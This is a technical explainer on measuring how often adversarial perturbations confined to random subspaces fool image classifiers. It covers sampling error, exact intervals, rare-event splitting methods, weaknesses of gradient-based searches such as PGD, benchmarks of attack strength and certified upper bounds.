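In the second row, the 99th percentile reveals the vulnerability but the 95th does not, because only one draw in 28 includes the coordinate that matters. In the first row, no quantile an experimenter could estimate would be close to 68%.

A paper should therefore also report the fooling rate of the best known subspace, using the same k, ε and norm as the average. For a network, this might be the span of the top gradient eigenvectors, the curvature subspace or a set of low-frequency patterns, whichever has the highest fooling rate on held-out inputs. This rate is a lower bound on what a well-informed attacker can achieve with k dimensions. The fooling rate in the full input space is an upper bound, so reporting both shows the most that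 a better subspace could add.

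## How is the average fooling rate estimated, and how large is the sampling error?

Nobody can test every input in every subspace, so experimenters estimate the average fooling rate from a sample. For a given k and ε, the procedure is:

1. Fix the set of inputs and the rule for what counts as a flip.
2. Take an input and draw a k-dimensional subspace at random.
3. Search the subspace for a perturbation of length at most ε that flips the input.
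4. Record 1 if the search finds one and 0 if it doesn't.
5. Repeat this for all the inputs and average the results.

Strictly, this estimates how often the search succeeds, which is lower than the fooling rate if the search misses flips. The calculations below assume it misses none.

Godfrey and colleagues draw a new subspace for every image and run 16 steps of PGD in it. For MNIST, they test 1,024 combinations of k and ε on 10,000 images, which takes about 164 million gradient computations. An experimenter could instead draw a handful of subspaces and test many inputs in each. Both designs give unbiased estimates, but their sampling errors can differ greatly.

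### A new subspace for every input

Suppose the N inputs are independent random draws and each gets its own subspace. Every result is then 1 with probability p, where p is the average fooling rate, and the results are independent of one another. A single result has variance p(1 − p), so the standard error of the average, which is its typical distance from p, is

√(p(1 − p)/N).

In the linear example with k = 28 and ε = 5.29, p is 67.4%, and 10,000 inputs give a standard error of 0.47 percentage points. With that many inputs, the standard error can't exceed 0.5 percentage points for any classifier, because p(1 − p) is largest at p = ½. Godfrey and colleagues give no confidence intervals, but each point on their curves averages 10,000 results, so its 95% interval is at most about ±1 percentage point. Sampling error could therefore hide only small differences between their rescaled curves.

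The method that gives this precision cannot also estimate the spread in fooling rate between subspaces, because its results are independent zeros and ones with the same p however large the spread is.

### A few subspaces, each tested on many inputs

Now suppose the experimenter draws m subspaces and tests each on n inputs of its own. Let τ be the standard deviation of FR(V; ε) between subspaces. For a given V, the share of inputs that flip has mean FR(V; ε) and variance FR(V; ε)(1 − FR(V; ε))/n. Averaged over subspaces, this variance is (p(1 − p) − τ²)/n. The rate itself also varies from one subspace to the next, which adds τ². Dividing the total by m gives the variance of the overall average:

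τ²/m + (p(1 − p) − τ²)/(mn).

With n = 1, this is the variance of the first design. Raising n shrinks only the second term, so the error from sampling few subspaces remains.

In the linear example, τ is about 6.3 points. Five subspaces leave a standard error of 2.8 points however many inputs the experimenter tests in each. About 270 attacks in 270 different subspaces would be just as precise. These are the results of spending 10,000 attacks in three ways:

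| Design | Standard error of the average | Estimate of τ |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 subspaces, 1 input each | 0.5 points | impossible |
| 100 subspaces, 100 inputs each | 0.8 points | 6.3 ± 0.7 points |
| 5 subspaces, 2,000 inputs each | 2.9 points | 6.3 ± 2.3 points |

The middle design looks like the best choice for estimating both quantities, because it loses little precision in the average and measures the spread fairly well.

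With few subspaces, the estimate can also be wrong without any sign of it in the data. The one-coordinate classifier's average fooling rate of 3.6% comes entirely from one draw in 28, so there is an 83% chance that five shared subspaces all miss the coordinate that matters. The experimenter would then report a fooling rate of 0% with no variation between subspaces. With 10,000 new subspaces, the standard error is 0.2 percentage points.

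Reusing subspaces can still make sense when they are uniformly random, because drawing and storing them takes a lot of computation and memory. With random coordinates, there is little reason to reuse them except to measure the spread.

### Measuring the spread

The measured rates of the subspaces vary more than the true rates because each measured rate has sampling error. In the linear example with 100 inputs per subspace, the standard deviation is 7.9 points for the measured rates and 6.3 for the true rates. To estimate τ², the variance of the true rates, the experimenter can compute r(1 − r)/(n − 1) for each measured rate r, average these values, and subtract the average from the variance of the measured rates.

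Estimating upper quantiles takes more subspaces than estimating the standard deviation. An experimenter has to draw 299 subspaces to have a 95% chance that at least one lies in the top 1%. If each subspace is tested on only a few inputs, the highest measured rate will tend to be too high, since it may come from a subspace that happened to get inputs on which the classifier is easily fooled.

The error bars that Dohmatob and colleagues plot around their fooling rates cover five runs with different starting weights. They show how much a curve might change if someone trained the network again, not how much it might change with a different subspace. Five trained networks could have similar rates that are all unusually high in the one subspace used to test them. For networks with purely random weights, the two kinds of variation are hard to separate, because new weights also change the gradients'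 directions relative to V. Dohmatob and colleagues don't say whether a bar shows the standard deviation of the five runs or the standard error of their mean, which is smaller by a factor of √5.

### Do the inputs count as a sample?

The standard error of 0.47 points treats the 10,000 inputs as a sample from a larger population. The error is smaller for an estimate of the average fooling rate on those particular inputs, because only the subspaces are random.

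Let q(x) be the probability that a random subspace contains a flip for the input x. The variance of the average is then the mean of q(x)(1 − q(x)), divided by N. In the linear example, q(x) is close to 0 or 1 for most inputs, because the alignment varies little between subspaces and most inputs are either well within the distance from the decision boundary at which a flip is possible or well beyond it. The mean of q(x)(1 − q(x)) is about 0.036, compared with 0.22 for p(1 − p), so the standard error falls to 0.2 points. About 84% of the variance in the first calculation comes from the choice of inputs.

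Estimating the mean of q(x)(1 − q(x)) over the inputs requires testing each input in at least two subspaces. With two subspaces per input, the estimate is half the fraction of inputs on which the two results differ.

### Exact intervals

A common 95% interval is the measured rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It works well when many inputs flip and many don't, but badly when either count is small. With 2 flips among 1,000 inputs, the interval runs from −0.08% to 0.48%, and with no flips it shrinks to a single point at zero.

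An exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) interval avoids this by using the binomial distribution directly. Its upper end is the rate at which the observed count or a lower one would have a probability of 2.5%, and its lower end is the rate at which the observed count or a higher one would have that probability. For 2 flips among 1,000 inputs, the exact interval is 0.02% to 0.72%. For 6,740 among 10,000, it is 66.5% to 68.3%, practically the same as the simple formula gives.

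Exact binomial intervals require independent results, so they suit the design with a new subspace for every input. With five shared subspaces, the results within each subspace are correlated. Treating all 10,000 results as independent would give an interval of about ±0.9 points in the linear example, which is too narrow. A valid interval must be computed from the five measured rates as the sample. Its half-width is typically about 8 points, because the standard error is 2.9 points and a 95% interval based on only five values extends 2.78 standard errors on each side instead of 1.96.

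### Comparing two classifiers

An experimenter comparing the vulnerability of two classifiers should test both on the same inputs and in the same subspaces. Storing the random number generator's seed is enough to reproduce the subspaces. Each input then gives a pair of results, and only the pairs in which one classifier is fooled and the other is not carry information about the difference in fooling rate.

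Suppose 10,000 inputs give these made-up counts:

| | B flips | B doesn't flip |
|---|---|---|
| A flips | 6,340 | 400 |
| A doesn't flip | 300 | 2,960 |

Classifier A has a fooling rate of 67.4% and B has 66.4%. If the rates came from separate samples, the difference of 1 point would have a standard error of 0.67 points and could easily be chance. With paired results, let b be the number of inputs that flip only for A and c the number that flip only for B. The standard error of the difference is

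√(b + c − (b − c)²/N) / N,

which is 0.26 points here. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 0.5 to 1.5 points, so A is very probably the more vulnerable classifier. An exact version, McNemar's test, asks how often 700 tosses of a fair coin would split as unevenly as 400 to 300. The answer is about once in 5,000 tries.

Pairing helps more when the inputs that are easy to flip for one classifier are also easy to flip for the other. This is probably often true of two networks trained on the same images. Pairing would help very little for two linear classifiers with weight vectors at right angles, because their scores on Gaussian inputs are independent.

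### Points on one curve

Experimenters often use the same inputs and subspaces for every budget ε. An input that flips at one budget then flips at every larger one, and the points on the curve share much of their sampling error. If the sample contains too many inputs near the boundary, the curve is too high over a range of budgets, so a smooth curve can still be inaccurate.

If the true rates at two budgets are F₁ and F₂, with F₁ the smaller, the correlation between their sampling errors is

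√( F₁(1 − F₂) / (F₂(1 − F₁)) ).

In the linear example with k = 28, the correlation is 0.94 between ε = 5 and ε = 5.29, and 0.29 between ε = 1 and ε = 5.29.

Drawing new subspaces at each budget weakens this dependence but doesn't remove it. Godfrey and colleagues draw new subspaces for every combination of k and ε, but they use the entire validation sets of MNIST and CIFAR-10 each time. The linear example suggests that most of the sampling error comes from the inputs, so their points probably remain strongly dependent. This dependence helps when comparing curves for different k, since an unusual set of images affects all the curves alike.

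Separate 95% intervals at each budget don't cover the whole curve with 95% probability, because any one of them can miss. If all budgets use the same pairs of inputs and subspaces, then by the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, the measured curve is within √(ln 40/(2N)) of the true one at every budget with at least 95% probability. With 10,000 inputs, this is 1.4 percentage points, not much more than the ±1 point for a single budget.

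### When no flip turns up

Random noise flips labels far less often than a search does, so a sample may contain no flips. If the true rate is p, the chance of no flips in N independent draws is (1 − p)^N, which is 5% when p is about 3/N. If 10,000 draws produce no flips, we can conclude only that the rate is below about 0.03%, at 95% confidence. Sutton and colleagues drew 2,000 random perturbations for each image, so an image with no flips could still have a rate of up to 0.15%.

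Estimating a small rate takes even more draws than bounding it. The relative error of the estimate is about 1/√(Np), so an error of 10% requires about 100 flips. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) gives the equivalent rule that a probability near 10⁻ʳ takes about 10ʳ⁺² draws to estimate.

Such tiny rates arise mainly when the experimenter studies a single input. *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2023) points out that a rate averaged over inputs is usually large enough for plain sampling, because a few fragile inputs contribute most of the flips. In the linear example, the noise fooling rate at ε = 1 is 1.1%, so 10,000 draws with a new input each time would give about 114 flips and a standard error of 0.1 percentage points.

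The rate at one input can be far smaller. In the linear example, noise of length 5.29 flips the label of an input at distance 1 from the boundary in about one draw in 20 million. Estimating this rate to within 10% by plain sampling would take about 2 billion draws.

### Multilevel splitting

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, estimate such probabilities by multilevel splitting. The method breaks a rare event into a chain of events that are each fairly common. It needs a score s that shows how close a noisy input is to changing label. They use the largest score of any other label minus the score of the original label, so the label flips when s reaches zero. The steps are:

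1. Draw N noisy versions of the input and compute s for each.
2. Find the level that the top 10% of the versions reach. If this level is above zero, use zero instead. Record the fraction of versions that reach the chosen level.
3. Discard the versions below the level and copy the survivors at random until there are N versions again.
4. Move every version by a series of small random steps, rejecting any step that would take it below the level. The steps must also preserve the original noise distribution, which a standard procedure called Metropolis–Hastings ensures.
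5. Repeat from step 2 until the level reaches zero, then multiply all the recorded fractions.

For the input with a rate of one in 20 million, seven rounds would each keep 10% of the versions, and about 48% of the versions in the eighth would flip, which gives 0.1⁷ × 0.48 = 4.8 × 10⁻⁸. Webb and colleagues used 10,000 versions and 1,000 small steps per round in some of their experiments. With those settings, this estimate would take about 70 million evaluations of the classifier. If the small steps made the versions fully independent, the relative error would be about 8%. Plain sampling would need over 3 billion draws to match it. The advantage of splitting grows quickly for rarer events, because each tenfold drop in the rate adds one round to splitting but multiplies the number of draws plain sampling needs by ten.

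The basic method would never stop if no flip existed, because the level would keep rising toward a value below zero. Webb and colleagues therefore stop it when the running product falls below a chosen minimum and report a probability of zero.

The first test of splitting used a small network with six inputs that predicts whether two cars will collide. Other researchers had already proved which of 500 properties the network could violate. Splitting found a violation for all 172 properties that could be violated and for none of the other 328. Plain sampling with 10 billion draws missed eight of the rarest violations.

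They then tried image classifiers, with noise drawn uniformly from an ℓ∞ ball around a test image. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, they used a network with two hidden layers and compared splitting with 5 billion plain draws. The two methods agreed closely at noise levels where flips were common enough for plain sampling to measure. Splitting needed more small steps per round to reach similar accuracy on CIFAR-10, which has about four times as many input dimensions as MNIST. Splitting also agreed with plain sampling on a CIFAR-100 network with about 2 million parameters, and took 5 to 15 minutes per estimate, compared with an hour for plain sampling.

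The size of a very small rate can be interesting. For example, Webb and colleagues trained an MNIST network to resist ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 0.1 and tracked its flip probability during training. The probability fell for noise of size 0.2, but for noise of size 0.3 it began to rise again after about 20 passes through the training data.

### What splitting can miss

A positive estimate proves that a flip exists, because the method has found one. An estimate of zero doesn't prove that there are none, since Webb and colleagues acknowledge that flips can occupy a region with a probability below the chosen minimum, or even one with no volume. They consider the method less suitable when a capable attacker chooses the perturbations, because the attacker needs only one flip, however rare it is under random noise.

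Even a positive estimate can be wrong if the small steps don't explore enough. Suppose the score rises toward a large region where the label almost flips, but the label actually flips only in a small region elsewhere. The early rounds may discard every version near the small region, and small steps from the remaining versions may never reach it. The estimate is unbiased if each round samples perfectly and the score has a continuous distribution. Webb and colleagues found that keeping too large a fraction of the versions in each round introduced bias, and that taking more small steps reduced the bias.

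Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SCARCE*, found a much larger error in a closely related method called subset simulation. On 100 MNIST images, the average flip rate was 0.40% according to a reference of one million plain draws per image, but subset simulation gave 0.96%, about 2.4 times as high. They attribute the error to the levels, which they say lead the method to count flips too readily. Their own method replaces the usual score with a measure of how close an input lies to known failures in a learned representation. Its average estimates were within about 0.3% of the reference, and its mean absolute error was roughly 400 to 500 times smaller than that of subset simulation.

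Flips that occur at a rate of 0.4% aren't especially rare, though. Plain sampling would estimate that rate to within 10% with about 25,000 draws, so the MNIST experiment tests accuracy more than the ability to find rare flips. The new method also needs examples of failures to learn from, which may be hard to collect when failures are extremely rare. Wang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the estimate is at most 20 times too high with 95% confidence. They prove no limit on how far it could be too low, and an underestimate is the more dangerous mistake in a safety test.

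The close agreement in one study and the large error in the other suggest that the method's accuracy depends heavily on its settings. An experimenter can check the settings by first running the method at a noise level high enough for plain sampling to work and comparing the results, as Webb and colleagues did, although agreement there doesn't guarantee accuracy at lower noise levels.

### A test instead of an estimate

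Often the exact probability matters less than whether it is below some acceptable limit. *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2021) adapts splitting to test this. In each round, the method discards only the version with the lowest score and replaces it with a moved copy of another. The user chooses a critical probability and an acceptable risk of error, which together determine the number of rounds. If the lowest score is still below zero after the last round, the method certifies that the flip probability is under the critical value.

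With only two versions, a critical probability of 10⁻¹⁰ and a risk of 1%, the test takes at most 64 rounds. Each round uses about 50 evaluations of the classifier, for a total of about 3,200. Plain sampling would need 46 billion draws without a flip to support the same conclusion. Lowering the critical probability to 10⁻³⁰ raises the number of rounds only to 167.

The 1% risk is exact only if each replacement is independent of the other versions. With a finite number of small steps, it is approximate. Tit and colleagues prove that, under a condition on how the steps explore the space, the approximation improves exponentially fast as the number of steps grows, but they don't determine how many steps a particular network needs.

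Two versions are enough for the test but too few to estimate the probability accurately. If the method ran until it found a flip, each round would halve the estimate, and the number of rounds would follow a Poisson distribution. For a true probability of 10⁻¹⁰, a typical run would take about 46 rounds and give an estimate of 2⁻⁴⁶, about 7,000 times too low. The estimate is still unbiased, because a few runs find a flip early and give values far above 10⁻¹⁰. Reducing the relative error to 10% would take about 2,300 versions.

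### Using the gradient

The small steps in these methods are random, so many lead away from a flip. Tit and colleagues (2023) guide the steps with the classifier's gradient. A gradient can't guide a version across a sharp level, so they replace the levels with weights that decrease smoothly as the score gets further from a flip. They make the weights steeper over successive rounds, until only versions that flip the label have any weight. They move the versions by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which treats each version as a particle rolling on a landscape defined by the weights.

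They compared this with the method of Webb and colleagues on a linear classifier, where the true probability is known, and counted each gradient as two evaluations. At a probability of 10⁻⁶, using gradients gave a modest advantage that disappeared as the number of evaluations grew. At 10⁻¹², the gradient-based methods were clearly more accurate even with many evaluations. This test favors gradient-based methods because a linear classifier's gradient always points straight at the boundary.

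Tit and colleagues also prove that their estimator is unbiased, but warn that rare-event estimates tend to be too low in most runs and far too high in a few. Averaging the probabilities from several independent runs is therefore safer than trusting one run. Averaging their logarithms or taking the median would preserve the underestimate. Close agreement between a few runs is weak evidence of accuracy, because they may all have missed the same rare region.

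## Why can a measured fooling rate be too low?

The subspace fooling rate FR(V; ε) counts every input that some allowed perturbation can flip, but an experiment counts only the inputs for which its search finds such a perturbation. If the search misses some, the measured rate will be too low on average. Suppose the true rate is 67.4% and the search succeeds on nine in ten of the inputs that can be flipped. With 10,000 inputs, the measured rate would be about 60.7%, with a 95% interval from 59.7% to 61.6%. Testing more inputs would narrow this interval but would not correct for the missed flips.

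### Steps that are too short

PGD can miss flips because its perturbations don't use the whole budget. Godfrey and colleagues found that with some standard step sizes, the perturbations were much shorter than ε, so the attack in effect tested a smaller budget.

With T steps, a natural step length is ε/T. A linear classifier has the same gradient everywhere, so all the steps point the same way and move the image exactly ε in total. A network's gradient changes direction as the image changes. If each step pointed in a random direction, the steps would be almost at right angles in a high-dimensional space. Their squared lengths would then add up, so T steps of length η would end about η√T from the start. With 16 steps of ε/16, that is only ε/4. In the linear example with k = 28 and ε = 5.29, moving only ε/4 would lower the average fooling rate from 67% to about 20%.

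Godfrey and colleagues therefore use a step size of η = 2ε/√T, twice the value that would make a random walk end at a distance of about ε. For their 16 steps, this gives ε/2. If the perturbation grows longer than ε, they shrink it back to length ε. They concede that real gradients almost certainly don't behave like random steps, but they mainly wanted to avoid steps that are too small.

Under the ℓ∞ norm, each step changes every available coordinate by η, up or down. They choose η so that the coordinate that drifts furthest in a random walk reaches ε, then double that value, as before. When all 150,528 coordinates of an ImageNet image are available, η is about 0.11ε. A coordinate whose gradient keeps the same sign reaches ε in nine steps, but one whose gradient changes sign at random typically moves by only 0.46ε. A perturbation can therefore reach the ℓ∞ budget in one coordinate and leave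 much of it unused in the others.

### Trouble with the ℓ1 norm

The ℓ1 success rates that Godfrey and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet sometimes fell as the budget ε rose, which a true subspace fooling rate cannot do. One possible cause is that they check the network's label only after the last step. The steps get longer as ε grows, so the search may enter a region with a different label and leave it again. Keeping any label change found along the way would prevent this. In *AttackBench*, a comparison of attack implementations, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) always keep the best perturbation found during a search, and they note that many implementations return only the last one.

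The direction of the steps is also poor under the ℓ1 norm. The best attack on a linear classifier changes only one coordinate, but the search that Godfrey and colleagues used moves along the gradient and shrinks the whole perturbation in proportion when it exceeds the budget, so it spreads the budget over all k coordinates. If w_S is the list of weights on those coordinates, the search changes the score by

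ε‖w_S‖₂² / ‖w_S‖₁,

while the best attack changes it by ε‖w_S‖_∞. For weights that resemble Gaussian random numbers, and ignoring pixel limits, the search achieves about 39% of the best possible change with 784 coordinates and 28% with 150,528.

This may also affect the comparison between subspaces. For such weights, the change the search achieves hardly depends on k once k is large, whereas the best attack gets weaker as k falls. The ℓ1 curves for different k may therefore have nearly coincided on MNIST partly because the search missed the stronger attacks available at larger k.

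Godfrey and colleagues also tried steps that change only the coordinate with the largest gradient. These worked about as well for small ε but worse for large ε, and failed on ImageNet. They suspect that 16 steps were too few. A 16-step search can change at most 16 coordinates, each by at most 1, so the perturbation's ℓ1 norm can't exceed 16, however large ε is.

Other searches commonly take 100 steps or more, and the gains beyond 100 steps seem small. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) cut the AutoAttack battery from 100 steps to 40 and dropped one of its attacks, and the measured accuracy rose by only about 0.5%. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, 2026) increased the FMN attack from 100 steps to 500, and the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 rose from 95.96% to 96.40%.

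### Gradients that don't lead to a flip

PGD needs a gradient that points toward a change of label. Suppose a program rounds every pixel value to one of 16 levels before the network receives the image. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD never moves, even though a slightly larger change may still flip the label.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a 2018 conference and found that seven relied on useless gradients. Some of these defences used operations without a proper derivative. Others added randomness, so that each gradient came from a different version of the classifier, or ran computations so long that the gradient vanished or exploded.

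They worked around each case. For an operation like rounding, they computed the network's output as usual but calculated the gradient as if the operation left the image unchanged. For a random defence, they averaged the gradient over many random draws at each step. These methods reduced the accuracy of six of the seven defences to 9% or less, leaving aside the adversarial training that some of the defences added. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, which didn't have this problem, kept an accuracy of 47%.

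Rounding errors can cause a milder version of the same failure in an ordinary network. PGD usually raises the cross-entropy loss, and the part of this loss's gradient that would lower the current label's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives to that label. When the label's score exceeds the others by more than about 17, p rounds to 1 in 32-bit arithmetic, and this part of the gradient vanishes. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) studies errors of this kind.

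Some attacks avoid the problem with a loss called DLR, which divides one difference between the classifier's scores by another and so doesn't change if all the scores grow tenfold. The choice of loss can make a large difference. On ImageNet under the ℓ2 norm, the original implementation of APGD, a refinement of PGD, scored 36.2% in AttackBench, while another library's version scored 95.9%. Cinà and colleagues noted that the first used cross-entropy by default and the second used DLR.

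### Keeping pixel values in range

Pixel values must stay between 0 and 1. If V allows changes only to chosen coordinates, clipping each value to this range keeps the perturbation in V. In a general subspace, clipping even one coordinate can take the perturbation out of V.

For example, an attacker might have to add the same amount to both pixels of the image (0.9, 0.5). Adding 0.3 gives (1.2, 0.8), which is clipped to (1, 0.8). The change is now (0.1, 0.3), which isn't in V. Godfrey and colleagues project such a change back onto V, which here gives a change of (0.2, 0.2) and an image of (1.1, 0.7), outside the pixel range again. Alternating between clipping and projecting would converge to (0.1, 0.1), the largest increase that satisfies both constraints.

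Their procedure ends with the projection, so in uniformly random subspaces it can produce images with impossible pixel values. Unlike the other problems, this one can make the measured rate too high. It matters a great deal for MNIST, because most pixels of a digit are black and can only become brighter. If a digit has 600 black pixels, Wendel's theorem implies that a uniformly random subspace of dimension 200 has a probability of less than 10⁻¹⁵ of containing any nonzero perturbation that darkens none of them. An attacker restricted to such a subspace and to valid pixel values could almost never change this digit's label, whatever the budget. The flips that Godfrey and colleagues found in small uniform subspaces of MNIST must therefore come mostly from images outside the pixel range.

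Photographs usually have fewer pixels at the minimum or maximum value, but a black border or an overexposed sky has the same effect. Random coordinates avoid the problem because an attacker can always brighten a black pixel without changing any other.

Enforcing a limit only after the search can make the measured rate far too low. Shirian and colleagues limited the perturbation's ℓ1 norm and allowed each coordinate to change by at most 16/255. When they ran FMN on CIFAR-10 without the coordinate limit and trimmed the finished perturbations to meet it, only 3.8% of the images changed label, compared with about 92% when they enforced both limits during the search. The search can make up for a limit on one coordinate by changing others more, but only if the limit applies while it is running.

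### Storing a random subspace

A uniformly random subspace with a tenth of ImageNet's dimensions has a 9-gigabyte basis, which also slows the search. PGD multiplies by this basis at every step to turn k coordinates into an image, and again to turn the image's gradient into k coordinates. Each multiplication takes about 2.3 billion products. This computation leaves less time for additional steps and restarts, though the memory use doesn't bias the result by itself.

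A structured random rotation is a much cheaper substitute:

1. Flip the sign of each of the d coordinates with probability ½.
2. Apply a fast transform that preserves lengths, such as the discrete cosine transform, which expresses a list of numbers as a sum of waves.
3. Choose k of the d resulting coordinates at random and let the attacker change only those.

Reversing the first two steps turns the attacker's changes into a perturbation of the image. The experimenter has to store only the signs and the chosen positions, which take up less than 100 kilobytes in this example, and each transform takes only a few million operations.

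The mean squared alignment with any fixed direction is still exactly k/d, because the rotation preserves lengths and the choice of coordinates is random. The rotation also removes the main weakness of random pixel coordinates. If a linear classifier has all its weight on one pixel, the cosine transform spreads that weight over nearly all the new coordinates, so almost every draw has an alignment close to √(k/d).

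The resulting subspaces aren't exactly uniform, and the alignment may vary less between draws than it should. Repeating the first two steps with new signs should bring the distribution closer to uniform. An experimenter can check the substitute on MNIST, where sampling truly uniform subspaces takes little compute. Clipping remains a problem because these subspaces also mix all the pixels.

### How to detect a weak search

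A set of perturbations contains at least as many flips as any of its subsets. If the measured rate is higher for a subset, and the difference is too large to come from sampling, the search of the full set missed some flips.

Shirian and colleagues found that APGD with only an ℓ1 limit flipped 63.5% of the ImageNet images that a vision transformer had classified correctly. Adding a limit of 32/255 on each coordinate raised the rate to 78.75%. Every perturbation that satisfied both limits also satisfied the ℓ1 limit alone, so the first search missed flips on at least 15% of the images.

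The same check works for budgets and subspaces. If an experimenter puts the coordinates in a random order and uses the first k for each k, every subspace contains the smaller ones. A flip found with a smaller k or ε then remains valid for larger values. Carrying these flips forward improves the estimate but hides any downturns in the raw curves, so the experimenter should look at those curves first.

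Another test is to run the attack in the full input space with a very large budget, since the fooling rate must then reach 100%. In AttackBench, one library's implementation of the BB attack misled the CIFAR-10 networks on only 38% to 43% of images, even with no limit on the size of the perturbation. The test is unreliable in a small subspace, where the true rate may level off below 100%.

Restarting an attack from random points can find more flips. In tests by Shirian and colleagues on a ResNet-50, running APGD five times instead of once raised its success rate from 88.7% to 92.4%, still slightly below the 92.7% that a single run achieved with an extra limit of 64/255 per coordinate. Restarts can also weaken an attack if the total computation is fixed. AttackBench stopped each attack after 2,000 passes through the network, and one library's version of APGD used so many passes on restarts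 that it ended before trying smaller perturbation budgets.

It is also worth trying several kinds of search and counting an input as fooled if any of them changes its predicted class. At the same ℓ1 budget on the vision transformer, APGD succeeded on 63.5% of images, SLIDE on 71.1% and FMN on 76.0%. At least one of the searches should work without gradients, in case the gradients are useless.

Another check is to divide the margin by the alignment, which estimates the length of the shortest flip for each input. If the budget is several times this estimate and the search still fails, the experimenter should run that input again with more steps and restarts. Success rates that don't follow the scaling rule as k changes are also suspicious, although the rule is only approximate. Neither check is reliable when the gradient is misleading. For example, if rounding makes the gradient zero, the estimated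 distance is infinite, so the search's failure wrongly appears to be correct.

Athalye and colleagues suggested five signs that gradients are useless to an attack: a one-step attack does better than an iterative one, an attack without access to the network does better than one with access, an attack with no limit on perturbation size succeeds less than 100% of the time, random sampling finds label flips that the gradient search misses, and raising the limit on perturbation size doesn't raise the success rate. They cautioned that the list might not cover every case.

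It doesn't. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, examined a defence that adds random noise to a network's weights and shows none of the five signs. They tested it on 100 ImageNet classes with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255:

| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Without noise, PGD | 50.9% |
| With noise, PGD | 60.6% |
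| With noise, PGD with gradients averaged over 25 draws | 44.5% |

The noise seemed to make the network almost ten percentage points more robust, but a search designed for random networks showed that it had made the network easier to fool. A classifier that passes every general check may still need to be tested with an attack designed against its particular defence.

### How much do strong searches miss?

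In 2020, Croce and Hein combined four attacks into AutoAttack so that researchers could test defences without tuning each attack. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists the four as two versions of APGD, an attack called FAB that looks for small perturbations, and Square Attack, which uses no gradients. The RobustBench leaderboard adopted AutoAttack as its standard test, and *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 30 ImageNet models on the leaderboard at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255.

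AutoAttack finds noticeably more flips than PGD, even when PGD takes 100 steps. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tested both on robust models from RobustBench, using 1,000 ImageNet images and the same budget of 4/255. These are three of its results, with the fooling rate calculated as the share of correctly classified images that become wrong:

| Network | Clean accuracy | Fooling rate, PGD | Fooling rate, AutoAttack |
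|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet-50 (Chen) | 69.6% | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| XCiT-S12 transformer (Debenedetti) | 74.5% | 38.3% | 42.1% |
| ConvNeXt-S (Singh) | 75.0% | 25.2% | 28.5% |

For the Wide ResNet, PGD missed more than a fifth of the flips that AutoAttack found. The amount it misses also varies between networks, so using PGD alone exaggerates the difference in fooling rate between the Wide ResNet and the transformer. PGD reverses their order in accuracy under attack, putting the Wide ResNet 2.4 percentage points ahead, while AutoAttack puts it 0.7 points behind.

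AutoAttack misses flips too. AttackBench compared 102 attack implementations on nine networks and scored each one against the shortest successful perturbation that any of them found for each image. The best scores on ImageNet were 98% for the ℓ1 norm and 99.2% for the ℓ∞ norm, and no attack reached 100% for any norm. Godfrey and colleagues used a fixed step size, but none of the attacks ranked first did. Plain PGD ranked fourth under the ℓ∞ norm on CIFAR-10, but one library's version scored only 55.6% under the ℓ1 norm.

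Scionis and colleagues applied a similar score to AutoAttack as a whole and to their own combinations of attacks, which they chose to get the most from a limited number of passes through the network. These are the ranges for ten robust ImageNet models, five of which they had also used to choose the combinations:

| Norm | AutoAttack | Combination with 12,000 passes |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 96.3–99.2% | 98.3–99.4% |
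| ℓ2 | 93.7–97.8% | 98.4–99.8% |
| ℓ∞ | 98.3–99.6% | 99.1–99.6% |

A score of 94% reflects how much longer than necessary the attack's perturbations are on average, not the share of flips it finds at each budget. The loss in fooling rate may therefore be larger at budgets where many inputs have their shortest flip. The reference also comes from searches, so every score is too high if all the attacks miss the same short perturbation.

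The results suggest that, under the ℓ∞ norm on these networks, a careful combination of attacks misses little that the best available search finds. But all of these benchmarks let the attacker change every coordinate. A search that works well in the full space may do worse in a small subspace, where the budgets are larger and the boundary's curvature matters more, so experimenters who study subspaces should repeat part of this comparison inside V.

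### An upper limit from certificates

A search can prove only that a flip exists, so an upper limit on the fooling rate requires a proof that no flip exists, called a certificate. If an input has a certificate of radius ε in the full space, no perturbation within that radius in any subspace V can flip it.

One common certificate uses a Lipschitz constant, the largest amount by which a function can change per unit of distance. Suppose the label with the highest score leads every other label by at least g, and no such lead can shrink by more than L per unit of distance. Then any perturbation that flips the label has length at least g/L. This bound resembles the margin, but it is guaranteed because it divides by the steepest slope anywhere instead of the slope at the input.

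The exact Lipschitz constant of a network is very hard to compute, so researchers use upper bounds, which make the certified radius smaller. Many also train networks to have a small constant. *LiST* (2026) points out that strictly limiting the constant often prevents a network from producing the large leads that certification requires.

It also gives the inequality that connects certificates with attacks: certified accuracy is at most the true accuracy under attack, which is at most the accuracy that a search measures. For fooling rates on a fixed set of inputs, this becomes

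share flipped by the search ≤ FR(V; ε) ≤ 1 − share certified at radius ε.

If a search flips 390 of 1,000 inputs and certificates rule out a flip for another 450, the true rate on those 1,000 inputs is between 39% and 55%. A better search or a better certificate could settle the remaining 160.

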